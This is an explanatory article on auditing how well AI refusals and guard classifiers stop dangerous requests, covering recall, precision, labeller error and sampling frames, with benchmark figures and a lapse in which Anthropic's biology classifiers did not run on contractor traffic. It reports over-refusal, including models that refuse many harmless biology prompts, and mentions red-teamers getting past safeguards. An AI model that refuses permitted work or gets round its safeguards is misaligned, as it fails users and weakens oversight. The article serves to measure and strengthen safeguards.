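# Sampling Audits of AI Refusals and Harmful-Request Detection

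## Recall, precision and prevalence in an audit of refusals and filters

A coverage audit estimates the share of dangerous requests to an AI system that its safeguards stop. Companies that run large language models may claim that their products refuse or detect nearly all such requests. A large service receives millions of requests, too many to read, so an auditor checks the claim on a sample. The auditor judges whether each sampled request was dangerous and whether the safeguard stopped it, then uses these judgments to estimate how the safeguard performs on all requests.

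A safeguard can stop a request in two ways. The model may decline to help, which is a refusal, or a separate program called a classifier may read the traffic and flag or block the dangerous part, which is detection. Engineers call such a classifier a guard model or guardrail model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article by Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes two places for one: in front of the main model, where it screens what users send, and behind it, where it screens the answers, since an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. In the arithmetic below, "stopped" covers both refusing and blocking. Some classifiers only raise a flag for a human reviewer, and the user still receives the answer. The same formulas work for those classifiers with "flagged" in place of "stopped".

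The audited company develops the model or operates the service. The auditor may be a firm the company hires, a government institute, or an uninvited outside group. For example, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models and ranked their safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An outside group can always send its own test requests, but it can see the log of real users' requests only if the company shares it.

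### The two-by-two table

Every request is either dangerous or harmless under a written rule, the criterion. People disagree about where the criterion should draw the line, but we will assume for now that it is settled. The safeguard either stops each request or lets it pass. The table below shows the four possible combinations, with invented figures for a service that received ten million requests.

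| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,100 | 9,949,900 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

The 50,000 stopped requests are the stopped pool, and the other 9,950,000 are the passed pool. A dangerous request in the passed pool is a miss, and there are 100 of them. A harmless request in the stopped pool is a false alarm. The safeguard produced 49,100 false alarms, a fault generally called over-refusal.

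Recall is the share of dangerous requests that the safeguard stopped, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. A company that says it catches nearly everything is claiming high recall. Precision is the share of stopped requests that were dangerous, here 900 of 50,000, or 1.8%. Prevalence is the share of all requests that were dangerous, here 1,000 of 10,000,000, or 0.01%. Elusion is the share of passed requests that were dangerous, here 100 of 9,950,000, or about 0.001%.

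A precision of 1.8% looks like the mark of a broken filter. Mostly it reflects the low prevalence. This safeguard stops only 0.49% of harmless requests (49,100 of 9,999,000, its false-alarm rate), but there are almost ten thousand harmless requests for every dangerous one, so even a small rate yields a large pile. The relation is exact:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

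If prevalence is 5% and the safeguard is unchanged, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, the formula gives a precision of about 91%.

Prevalence also affects the measured performance of real classifiers. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, cites an earlier measurement on real user traffic, where a few percent of the input was harmful. A small Qwen3Guard model had a precision of 11.4% on that traffic, compared with 77.7% for Bielik Guard, a competing model. One of the paper's own test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful. A broad detector that flags many inputs scores well on sets like these. The paper concludes that the ranking of systems on one kind of data does not hold on the other. An auditor who receives a precision figure should therefore ask what share of the test items was harmful.

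### Where the measures come from

Lawyers had to work with these quantities before AI companies did. In a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side must hand over the documents that the other side properly requests, and the search may cover a company's entire email archive. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that the party holding the documents searches them on behalf of an opponent who cannot see the collection. A court can punish that party for returning too few of the relevant documents or for burying them among irrelevant ones. The law requires a reasonable effort, not perfection, but a party that wants to defend its search needs evidence that it found nearly all the relevant material. The field therefore developed ways to estimate recall from samples. An AI company that audits its own system is in much the same position, because it runs the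 search, holds the records and has an interest in the result.

The other source is content moderation on social media. Facebook publishes prevalence figures, such as 2 posts in 1,000 containing hate speech, which it obtains by labelling a sample of the content users saw. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the word. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that regulators should interpret it as precision and recall, because a platform could otherwise report whichever metric suits it best.

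### How accuracy and elusion mislead

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The safeguard in the table decides 9,950,800 of ten million requests correctly, so its accuracy is 99.51%. If the company switched it off, every request would get through. That would be the wrong decision for the 1,000 dangerous requests but the right one for the other 9,999,000, so accuracy would rise to 99.99%.

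Wei and colleagues built a working example. They made a filter out of ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was right nearly 95% of the time. It found 33% of the toxic comments. (A filter that removed nothing would have been right about 94% of the time.)

Elusion can be misread in a similar way. In the running example, a company could truthfully report that only about one in 100,000 of the requests it let through was dangerous. But with no safeguard at all the figure would be one in 10,000, which also sounds reassuring. Oard and Webber note that when relevant documents are few and the collection is large, a document search can find none of them and still have low elusion. The problem also exists at higher prevalence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate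 Generation* that if 1% of all items are relevant, and an audit establishes that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the total, recall may still be as low as 50%. Elusion is still worth measuring, because an auditor can estimate it directly from a sample of the passed pool and use it to help estimate recall.

### Why recall needs a false-alarm rate beside it

A filter that blocks every request has a recall of 100%. No company would run it, because it would make the service unusable, but some filters do have a milder form of this fault, and a test made up only of harmful requests cannot reveal it. For this reason, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public benchmarks into one test with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Among the general-purpose language models it tested as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the benign ones.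 OLMo-2-7B had the opposite problem, missing 54% of the harmful items and flagging 10% of the benign ones.

A typical classifier gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so recall depends partly on where the operator sets it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to choose the threshold. The first is to find the best balance between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. The second is to use the lowest score that any known harmful item received. This guarantees 100% recall on the items used to set the threshold, but not on new harmful requests, which may score lower. The model's own refusals have no such threshold, though a developer can make them more or less frequent through training and instructions.

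In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. One model, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, labels items as safe, unsafe or controversial. Deciding whether to count controversial items as safe or unsafe works like choosing between two thresholds. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

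| Qwen Guard on the same test | Controversial items pass | Controversial items count as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.75% | 83.97% |
| Precision | 89.12% | 68.79% |
| False-alarm rate | about 7% | about 46% |
| Rank by recall among the 14 models | 10th | 1st |

Both columns show the same model at different settings. Harsh and colleagues prefer the right-hand one because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content, and the extra false alarms seem tolerable on a test where more than half the items are unsafe. At the prevalence in the running example, however, the right-hand setting would stop about 840 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, compared with about 468 for the other, but would block some 4.6 million harmless requests, compared with about 690,000. The projected numbers of blocked harmless requests are probably too high, because all the safe items in the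 test come from a collection built to study toxic text, and ordinary requests to a chatbot should set off fewer alarms. But an auditor who saw only the figure of 84% would have no reason to check how many harmless requests were blocked.

Two safeguards with the same recall can differ just as widely. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 guard models, reports a miss rate of 9.58% and a false-alarm rate of 9.11% for PolyGuard-8B on user prompts. Its recall is therefore about 90%, nearly the same as that of the safeguard in the running example, but its false-alarm rate is more than eighteen times as high. If the test rates held on the same ten million requests, it would block about 911,000 harmless ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a study of high-risk medical questions, Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama-Guard-3-1B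 blocked 6.4% of the benign ones and ShieldGemma-2B blocked 1.3%.

The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma that blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries caught only 45% of the unsafe items in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. The two teams used different requests and may have used different settings, so the figures do not contradict each other. A recall figure for ShieldGemma is therefore incomplete without the requests and threshold used to measure it.

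Recall also doesn't measure the number of misses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real use. In the running example, that is 10% of 0.01%, or 100 misses in ten million requests. A service with the same recall and ten times the prevalence would miss 1,000 in the same number of requests. The paper describes its estimates as coarse, but the multiplication shows that a 1% failure rate produces more misses for a common kind of harm than for a rare one.

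How much over-refusal a given gain in recall is worth depends on how bad a miss is, and Hu writes this down as a cost per item:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Here λ (lambda) is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. With λ at 1 and harmful items at 5% or less, the model that does best in Hu's comparison is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items. Few people would choose that model to guard against serious danger, because they do not believe λ is 1. In the running example, the safeguard prevents 900 misses but raises 49,100 false alarms, about 55 for each miss prevented, so it beats having no safeguard only if a miss is at least 55 times as bad as a false alarm. A λ in the thousands or far higher seems easy to defend for a request that could contribute to mass casualties, and it would justify a lower threshold than the one in the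 example, but it would be absurd for rude language. No sample can settle the value of λ, but an auditor who publishes the false-alarm rate and the prevalence alongside the recall lets readers apply their own.

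## Deciding which requests count as dangerous and which answers count as refusals

The running example assumes that 1,000 of the ten million requests are dangerous. A different criterion for danger would change both that number and the recall of the same safeguard. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on biology requests and used two sets of requests to represent danger. The first contained research-style protein-design tasks in which the protein was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated organism. The second contained 15 requests that openly sought a harmful result, asked for usable procedures and gave no medical or defensive reason. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the first set and 96% of the second. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super refused 7% and 89%. Each company could truthfully publish either of its figures as the share of dangerous biology requests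 that its model refuses.

### Three meanings of "dangerous"

An auditor could call a request dangerous because it breaks the company's policy, because a full answer would be of real help in causing serious harm, or because the person asking means harm. These criteria give the same result for most requests but different results for borderline ones, and classifying a few of those differently can change a company's measured recall from 99% to 90%.

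A policy breach is the easiest of these to judge, since a reader only has to compare the request with a written rule. But companies change their rules. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe one such change at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Under the older policy on wrongdoing, the model refused any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for it or came too close to doing so. The newer policy's test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or sensitive data. A general overview of how a crime works could therefore be allowed under the newer policy even though it broke the older one. Recall figures from before and after such a change refer to different sets of requests, even if both sets are labelled "policy-violating".

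OpenAI's newer rule is close to the second meaning, real help, which is also what most people worry about. Real help is hard to measure because it depends on what the person could already do or find elsewhere. The direct way to measure it is an experiment on people. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with virology-related laboratory work. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people failed in both groups that it could have missed a real effect. Auditors can't run a trial for each sampled request, so in practice they rely on an expert's opinion of whether an answer gives real help. For requests in the stopped pool, there is no answer to judge, so the expert has to imagine the full answer and what it would have contributed.

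Intent often matters in law, but a log of requests does not record it. Yuan and colleagues had a model sort prompts into benign, dual-use (seemingly legitimate but open to harmful use) and malicious from the wording alone. They concede that the sorting is subjective and that their classifier leaned towards "malicious". It is also easy to read too much into wording. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model answers a technical question in full, then refuses a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for exactly the same information. Both decisions are defensible if judged by apparent intent, but one must be wrong if judged by the help the information would actually give. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests for this inconsistency with matched prompts that keep the task fixed while varying the apparent intent. It finds models that look safe on average but behave inconsistently across versions of the same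 task.

A biology student might ask how to perform a common technique for working with viruses. The answer would be equally useful to a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker. The request is almost certainly harmless if the test is the student's intent. If the test is company policy, the result depends on how broadly the rule is written, and if the test is how much the answer would really help, the result depends on how much detail a full answer would contain. One way to settle such cases is to use scientific publication as the standard. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) takes its routine tasks from published methods, so a model that refuses them applies a stricter standard than the journals did. This is a reasonable defence against over-refusal, but it doesn't prove that an answer is safe, because a model can also help the reader troubleshoot a method, which a journal article cannot.

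A harmless request that forms part of a harmful project is harder to classify. Someone planning an attack might ask for help with a spreadsheet. The request breaks no rule and the answer gives little help by itself, but the person means harm. An auditor who reads requests one at a time will record it as harmless, which is correct under the first two meanings, but one who reads the whole conversation may disagree. The criterion therefore has to state whether it applies to a request, a conversation or an account. It may also need a clause on stated intent because, under OpenAI's newer policy, the model should decline to give even general information once a user has said they want to do harm.

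A verified researcher and a stranger may send the same request and get the same answer, but only the researcher is authorised to receive it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from a research centre on AI governance, recommends special access for vetted researchers and a separate account of the safeguards for each major way of offering a model. An audit that ignores access status will count every authorised answer as a miss. If verified researchers had sent 50 of the 100 missed requests in the running example and none of the stopped ones, excluding their requests would raise recall from 90% to about 95% (900 of 950). Marshall and colleagues point out that verification is imperfect because people can share credentials and because it is easier to confirm who someone is than what they intend.

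For an audit of catastrophic risks, real help seems the best of the three meanings, if experts turn it into a list of cases before anyone sees how the safeguard behaves. Otherwise the auditor will be tempted to decide that the requests the safeguard let through were not so dangerous.

### BioTIER as an outside criterion

BioTIER is such a list for biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published it in July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers.

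| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrowest and most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from people testing safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology: harmless topics, some close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

For a member of the public, the model should refuse the first two tiers, 398 prompts in all, and answer the third. For a verified scientist, it should refuse only 249 prompts. The design explicitly covers the researcher's case but not fragments, because each prompt stands alone.

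Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt to each of 52 models ten times. If the company's system reported that it had refused or filtered the request, they recorded a refusal. If there was an answer, three smaller AI models graded it by voting on whether it contained the specific content the prompt requested. If the answer was empty, the graders read the model's reasoning instead, when it could be recovered. If the reasoning was empty too, the researchers recorded a refusal.

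In first runs, models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 prompts. These figures measure recall on a test set, and some models' scores changed a lot in repeat runs within weeks. Eight of Anthropic's Claude models refused more than 90%. The full-size GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok reasoning models mostly refused between 65% and 80%, and the three Mistral models refused about 10%. Among models with downloadable weights, the highest refusal rate was 47%.

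Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts. The exceptions were largely the models that were best at refusing dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked first on the dangerous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked second, answered 78.7%. The refused harmless prompts clustered in topics close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary biology questions is probably lower.

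Reliable refusal is strongly linked to over-refusal among the models at the top of the table, but there are exceptions. Grok 4.20 refused 80% of the dangerous prompts in its first run and still answered at least 95% of the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues found a similar contrast on their protein-design tasks, where Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the requests about regulated organisms and toxins and 3% of the benign ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 100% and 77%. No model in either test refused more than 90% of the dangerous requests with almost no false alarms. Perhaps gaining the last few points of recall means accepting many more false alarms, or perhaps nobody has yet tuned a model well enough.

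In the most dangerous tier, one theme that SecureBio does not name accounts for 42–45% of the prompts that the four best models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they may be right. But when nearly every developer's model answers a whole theme, the developers may instead disagree with SecureBio that it is dangerous. A refusal rate cannot distinguish a failure to detect danger from a disagreement about what is dangerous, so an auditor who finds such a cluster should ask the company which it is.

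The two biology tests also gave different results for at least one model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the protein-design requests about regulated organisms and toxins, and 92% of the benign ones. On BioTIER, it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The requests differed, and the settings may have too, as with the two recall figures for ShieldGemma.

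### What counts as a refusal

Models often do something between answering and declining. Weidener and colleagues sort responses into five classes: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out substantive elements and adds caveats, an indirect refusal that deflects or answers a different question, a direct refusal, and a response with no usable content. The table shows the results of four counting rules applied to two models' responses to the same requests about regulated organisms and toxins.

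| What counts as a refusal | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals only | 6.4% | 81.7% |
| Direct refusals and unusable responses | 9.0% | 81.7% |
| Direct and indirect refusals | 17.0% | 81.7% |
| Everything except a full answer | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Grok and Gemini each gave a full answer 16.2% of the time. Grok refused nearly all the other requests outright, so the choice of rule barely changes its score. Gemini gave partial answers to 64% of the requests, so its score depends heavily on whether those count as refusals. Across all 19 models and all the prompts, the refusal rate is 30.2% for direct and indirect refusals, 31.5% with unusable responses added, and 47.3% with partial answers added. The methods section of *RefusalBench* defines its headline measure by the second rule in the table, but the results use the third.

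Partial answers are the most important of these cases because some companies now train for them. Yuan and colleagues taught GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out usable detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. A grader who looks only for phrases of refusal would record a good safe-completion as a miss. Counting any caveat as a refusal would be a worse mistake in the opposite direction, because a warning doesn't reduce the help in the text below it. The BioTIER graders avoid both mistakes by checking whether the response contains the requested information. If it does, they don't count it as a refusal, even if the information is incomplete or surrounded by disclaimers. They do count a response that offers only generic or related information.

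This rule fits the second meaning of "dangerous" well, since it applies the same test to the answer that the criterion applies to the request. It is still rough, because a partial answer might contain the one step that matters or only steps found in any textbook, and BioTIER counts both as failures to refuse. The rule also doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so Marshall and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on access to information. Conversely, a company can improve its figure by widening the definition of success. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) gives a headline figure of 88.9% for harmful requests that the model "refuses or pivots" on, alongside 81.5% compliance on harmless requests. A pivot to something safe deserves credit, but an auditor would want separate counts of refusals and pivots, and a sample of the pivots to read.

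When a filter blocks a response, the user receives nothing, so for measuring coverage the request counts as stopped, as it does in both biology tests. An empty response with no sign of a filter is more doubtful, because it may come from a crash or a length limit. On the requests about regulated organisms and toxins, DeepSeek R1 never refused, directly or indirectly, but 4.7% of its responses were unusable, so its refusal rate is either zero or 4.7%, depending on whether those count as refusals. The auditor can repeat the request and check how often harmless requests also get empty responses. If that happens about as often as it does for dangerous requests, the empty responses are probably faults and shouldn't count as refusals.

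### Correcting for a labeller's mistakes

Even with a clear criterion, the people or programs that apply it make mistakes, and when dangerous requests are rare a small error rate can swamp the result. Suppose that a reader goes through the whole passed pool of the running example, recognises all 100 misses, and wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as dangerous. That would be careful work by most standards. But the pool holds 9,949,900 harmless requests, so the reader creates about 9,950 false misses. If the labels in the stopped pool are correct, the apparent recall is

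900 ÷ (900 + 100 + 9,950) ≈ 8%

when the true figure is 90%. A random sample of the pool would contain false and real misses in the same proportions on average, so sampling does not remove the problem.

If the auditor knows the reader's error rates, there is a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let p be the true elusion, r the share of dangerous requests that the reader marks as dangerous, and f the share of harmless requests that the reader marks as dangerous. The share of the pool that the reader marks, q, is the sum of the correct marks and the false ones:

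q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides leaves q − f = p × (r − f), and so

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, r is 1, f is 0.001 and q is about 0.00101004. The formula gives an elusion of about 0.00001005, or 100 misses in 9,950,000, which brings recall back to 90%.

The trouble is that nobody knows f so exactly. If the auditor believes that f is 0.0009, the formula gives about 1,100 misses and a recall of 45%. If the auditor believes that it is 0.0011, the number of misses comes out negative. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who measure harmful content at Pinterest, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

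Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + p² × Var(r) + (1 − p)² × Var(f)] ÷ (r − f)²

When p is close to zero, uncertainty about r has almost no effect on the result, while uncertainty about f carries over almost in full. To reduce the standard error of f to the size of the elusion, the auditor would have to check the reader's labels on about ten million requests known to be harmless, which is as many as the service received. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, f is 99% of the measured rate, so the correction is essential, but the uncertainty about f makes it almost useless.

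Readers make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others, so an auditor should estimate the error rates r and f on items drawn in the same way as the audit sample. Rates estimated from a convenient set of test items may be wrong for the real pool.

Overlooking dangerous requests doesn't change the measured recall if the reader recognises the same share in both pools. At 90% in each, the counts become 810 stopped and 90 passed, and recall is still 90%. But misses are probably harder to recognise than the requests the safeguard caught, since the safeguard has already failed to detect them. If the reader recognises 90% in the stopped pool and 50% in the passed pool, the apparent recall is 810 of 860, or 94%. Overlooked misses can therefore make a safeguard look better than it is, whereas false marks make it look worse.

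### Second readings and checks on AI graders

It is better to reduce f before correcting for what remains. In a sample of 100,000 passed requests, the reader in the example would mark about 101, of which one would be a real miss. Experts have time to study 101 requests closely and overrule the reader. They cannot recover dangerous requests that the reader never marked, so the auditor also needs to estimate r, for instance by mixing requests that experts have already judged dangerous into the reader's work.

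A second ordinary reader costs less than an expert. If two readers each wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, their mistakes are independent, and a miss counts only when both agree, then the 9,950 false misses in the full pool fall to about 10 and apparent recall is 89%. But their mistakes may well not be independent. Dobi and colleagues report that experts at Pinterest who review false marks typically find borderline material rather than plainly innocent content. Borderline material is likely to mislead the second reader too. If the second reader repeated one in ten of the first reader's mistakes, about 995 false misses would remain and apparent recall would be 45%.

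Dobi and colleagues compared one trained reviewer with a majority vote of three, using labels settled by experts as the reference. The majority found about 3 percentage points more of the violations in each of two policy areas, and its false-positive rate was 1.9 points lower in one area and 1.3 points lower in the other. The single reviewer's false-positive rate in the first area must therefore have been at least 1.9%, which is nineteen times the 1 in 1,000 used in the running example. The test items may have been harder than ordinary traffic, but 1 in 1,000 seems optimistic for a single reader.

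AI graders need the same scrutiny. In one of the policy areas, the share of violations that individual models found ranged from 14 percentage points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three models had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below the reviewer's, but the share of violations it found was also 5 points lower. Pinterest tests its AI labeller on expert-labelled items before using it, then sends a random sample of the labeller's daily work to human readers.

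Both biology tests use AI graders to judge the models' responses, and both report high agreement among the graders. The three BioTIER graders agreed on about 96% of the answers they judged, though they came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models were also being tested. Weidener and colleagues chose graders from companies with no model in the main test. Agreement among these graders averaged 0.887 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also compared the panel with a simple program that searches for refusal phrases, which they had used on the 15 openly harmful requests. The panel and the program agreed on 97.3% of 150 responses, and in all four disagreements the program had missed a hedged refusal.

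High agreement shows that graders apply a rule consistently, but three grading models can share a mistake, and only a comparison with expert labels would reveal it. The three best models on BioTIER refused 96.4%, 95.5% and 94.9% of the dangerous prompts, a spread of 1.5 points. The graders disagreed on about 4% of the answers they read, so differences in grading alone could change the order of these models.

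## Which requests the sample is drawn from

An auditor has to decide which requests to grade. The target population is the set of requests that the company's claim is about, such as every request sent to any of its models in the past year. The sampling frame is the list or log the auditor samples from. A random sample supports an estimate for the frame, and that estimate applies to the target population only if the frame and the population match.

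In the running example, the log holds all ten million requests. Suppose that the company also gives contractors access through a separate system that keeps no log, and that they send another 100 dangerous requests. The auditor will still find a recall of about 90%. If the safeguard stopped all 100 of the unlogged requests, the true figure is 1,000 of 1,100, or 91%. If it stopped none of them, the true figure is 900 of 1,100, or 82%. With c as the share of all dangerous requests that the frame contains, the general relation is

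recall in the population = c × recall inside the frame + (1 − c) × recall outside the frame

A larger sample makes the estimate of recall inside the frame more precise but gives no information about recall outside it. The auditor usually doesn't know c either, because nobody has counted the dangerous requests that the log leaves out.

A sampling frame can also include test requests that don't belong in it. Staff and hired testers send dangerous requests on purpose, and dangerous requests from real users are so rare that the tests may outnumber them. If the log mixes the two, the auditor may end up measuring how well the safeguard handles the company's own tests.

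Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked about the frame, specifically which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. It also asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Incidents could also have occurred in runs that Anthropic did not review.

### The gap in Anthropic's human-feedback traffic

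Anthropic has also disclosed that a safeguard failed to cover a whole stream of traffic for eleven months. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors supply the company with people who converse with its models and rate the answers. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revealed that the classifiers did not run on any of this human-feedback traffic until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the disclosure at length, reports about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

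The cause was a flag intended only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' alerts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the disclosures, makes clear that Anthropic kept the conversations themselves. But the system recorded no alerts, so none reached a reviewer.

If an auditor had tested the classifiers in January 2026 with a sample from the classifiers' own records, the sample would have included none of the contractors' traffic, because those records didn't contain it. Even after reading every entry without error and calculating the exact recall for the recorded traffic, the auditor would have had no sign that the classifiers were stopping nothing in the contractors' traffic.

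A frame built from stored conversations would have included the contractors' traffic only if someone had thought to include it. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It based this rating partly on the classifiers and the manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were exempt in practice, but the vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic now says that many vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. According to The Next Web, the company concedes that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its rating for that period to low.

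An auditor can look for gaps like this without reading any conversations. For each route by which requests reach a model, the number of requests the model answered should match the number the classifiers examined. A discrepancy of 133 million would be easy to notice. The auditor can also send a few marked test requests by each route and check that they appear in the records. Both checks require a complete list of routes, which is another reason for the route-by-route account that GovAI recommends.

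After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent through the platforms in the affected period. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with potential dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

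About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming exercises. An auditor who estimated recall from this traffic without removing those transcripts would have learned almost nothing about ordinary contractors.

The review is fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but its strength depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed. Experts could estimate this directly by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag, but the press accounts mention no such sample. As a partial check, Anthropic could count how many of the dangerous conversations from the red-teaming exercises Sonnet 5 flagged.

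Setting the red-teaming transcripts aside also has a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would look like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, finding nothing wrong in them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 34 bad ones in the group.

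Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This assumes that serious help with a weapon takes sustained interaction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, thezvi (2026) agrees that sustained use is the greater risk but objects that someone stuck on one particular step might need only one good answer. The objection seems right for a person who already has most of the necessary skills, and average conversation length can't rule out one such person among 50,000. Anthropic also concludes from the episode that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

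### Traffic logs, prompt sets and red-team requests

Of the usual sampling frames, only a log of user traffic consists of real use. If an auditor draws a random sample from the log and estimates that the safeguard stopped 95% of the dangerous requests, the estimate and its confidence interval apply only to that log in that period. They don't apply to traffic outside the log or to traffic a month later, when both the users and the model may have changed. The figure also doesn't mean that 95% of the people who sought dangerous help failed to get it, because someone who is refused may rephrase the request and try again. If the safeguard stops nine of a person's attempts and misses the tenth, its recall on that person's requests is 90% even though the person got the answer.

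A written set of test prompts, such as BioTIER, avoids many practical problems. Its writers know which prompts are dangerous, every model receives the same ones, and no user's privacy is at stake. The set can also cover dangers that rarely appear in real traffic. But the prompts aren't a random sample of real use, so a model that refuses 95% of them may refuse a different share of the dangerous requests that users send.

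Suppose a test set has 400 dangerous prompts, half of them plainly worded and half ambiguous. The model refuses all 200 plain prompts and 180 of the ambiguous ones, so it refuses 95% overall. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 97%. But if nine in ten dangerous requests from real users are ambiguous, the same model will refuse 91% of them, and if nine in ten are plain, it will refuse 99%, and both figures fall outside the interval. The formula treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. The most natural candidate for that population is all the prompts the same people might have written in the same way, which can differ from the requests real users send. Running each prompt ten times, as the BioTIER researchers did, gives a more reliable figure for those prompts but does not make them more like real use.

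Red-teamers produce a third kind of frame. They choose their requests after seeing how the safeguard responds, so a 95% refusal rate depends on their skill, the time they had and how they counted attempts. If 20 testers each send 100 dangerous requests and the safeguard stops 1,900 of the 2,000, all 100 misses might come from one tester, or five might come from each. The refusal rate is 95% in both cases, but in the second every tester got through. It would be more useful to report how many testers got through and how long it took them.

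Results also vary with who does the testing. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources. If a weaker team had found nothing, its result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the safeguards were strong. Red-team requests are probably harder to stop than ordinary ones, but a team may never think of a kind of request that users send every day, so the refusal rate on red-team requests should not be treated as a lower bound on recall in real use.

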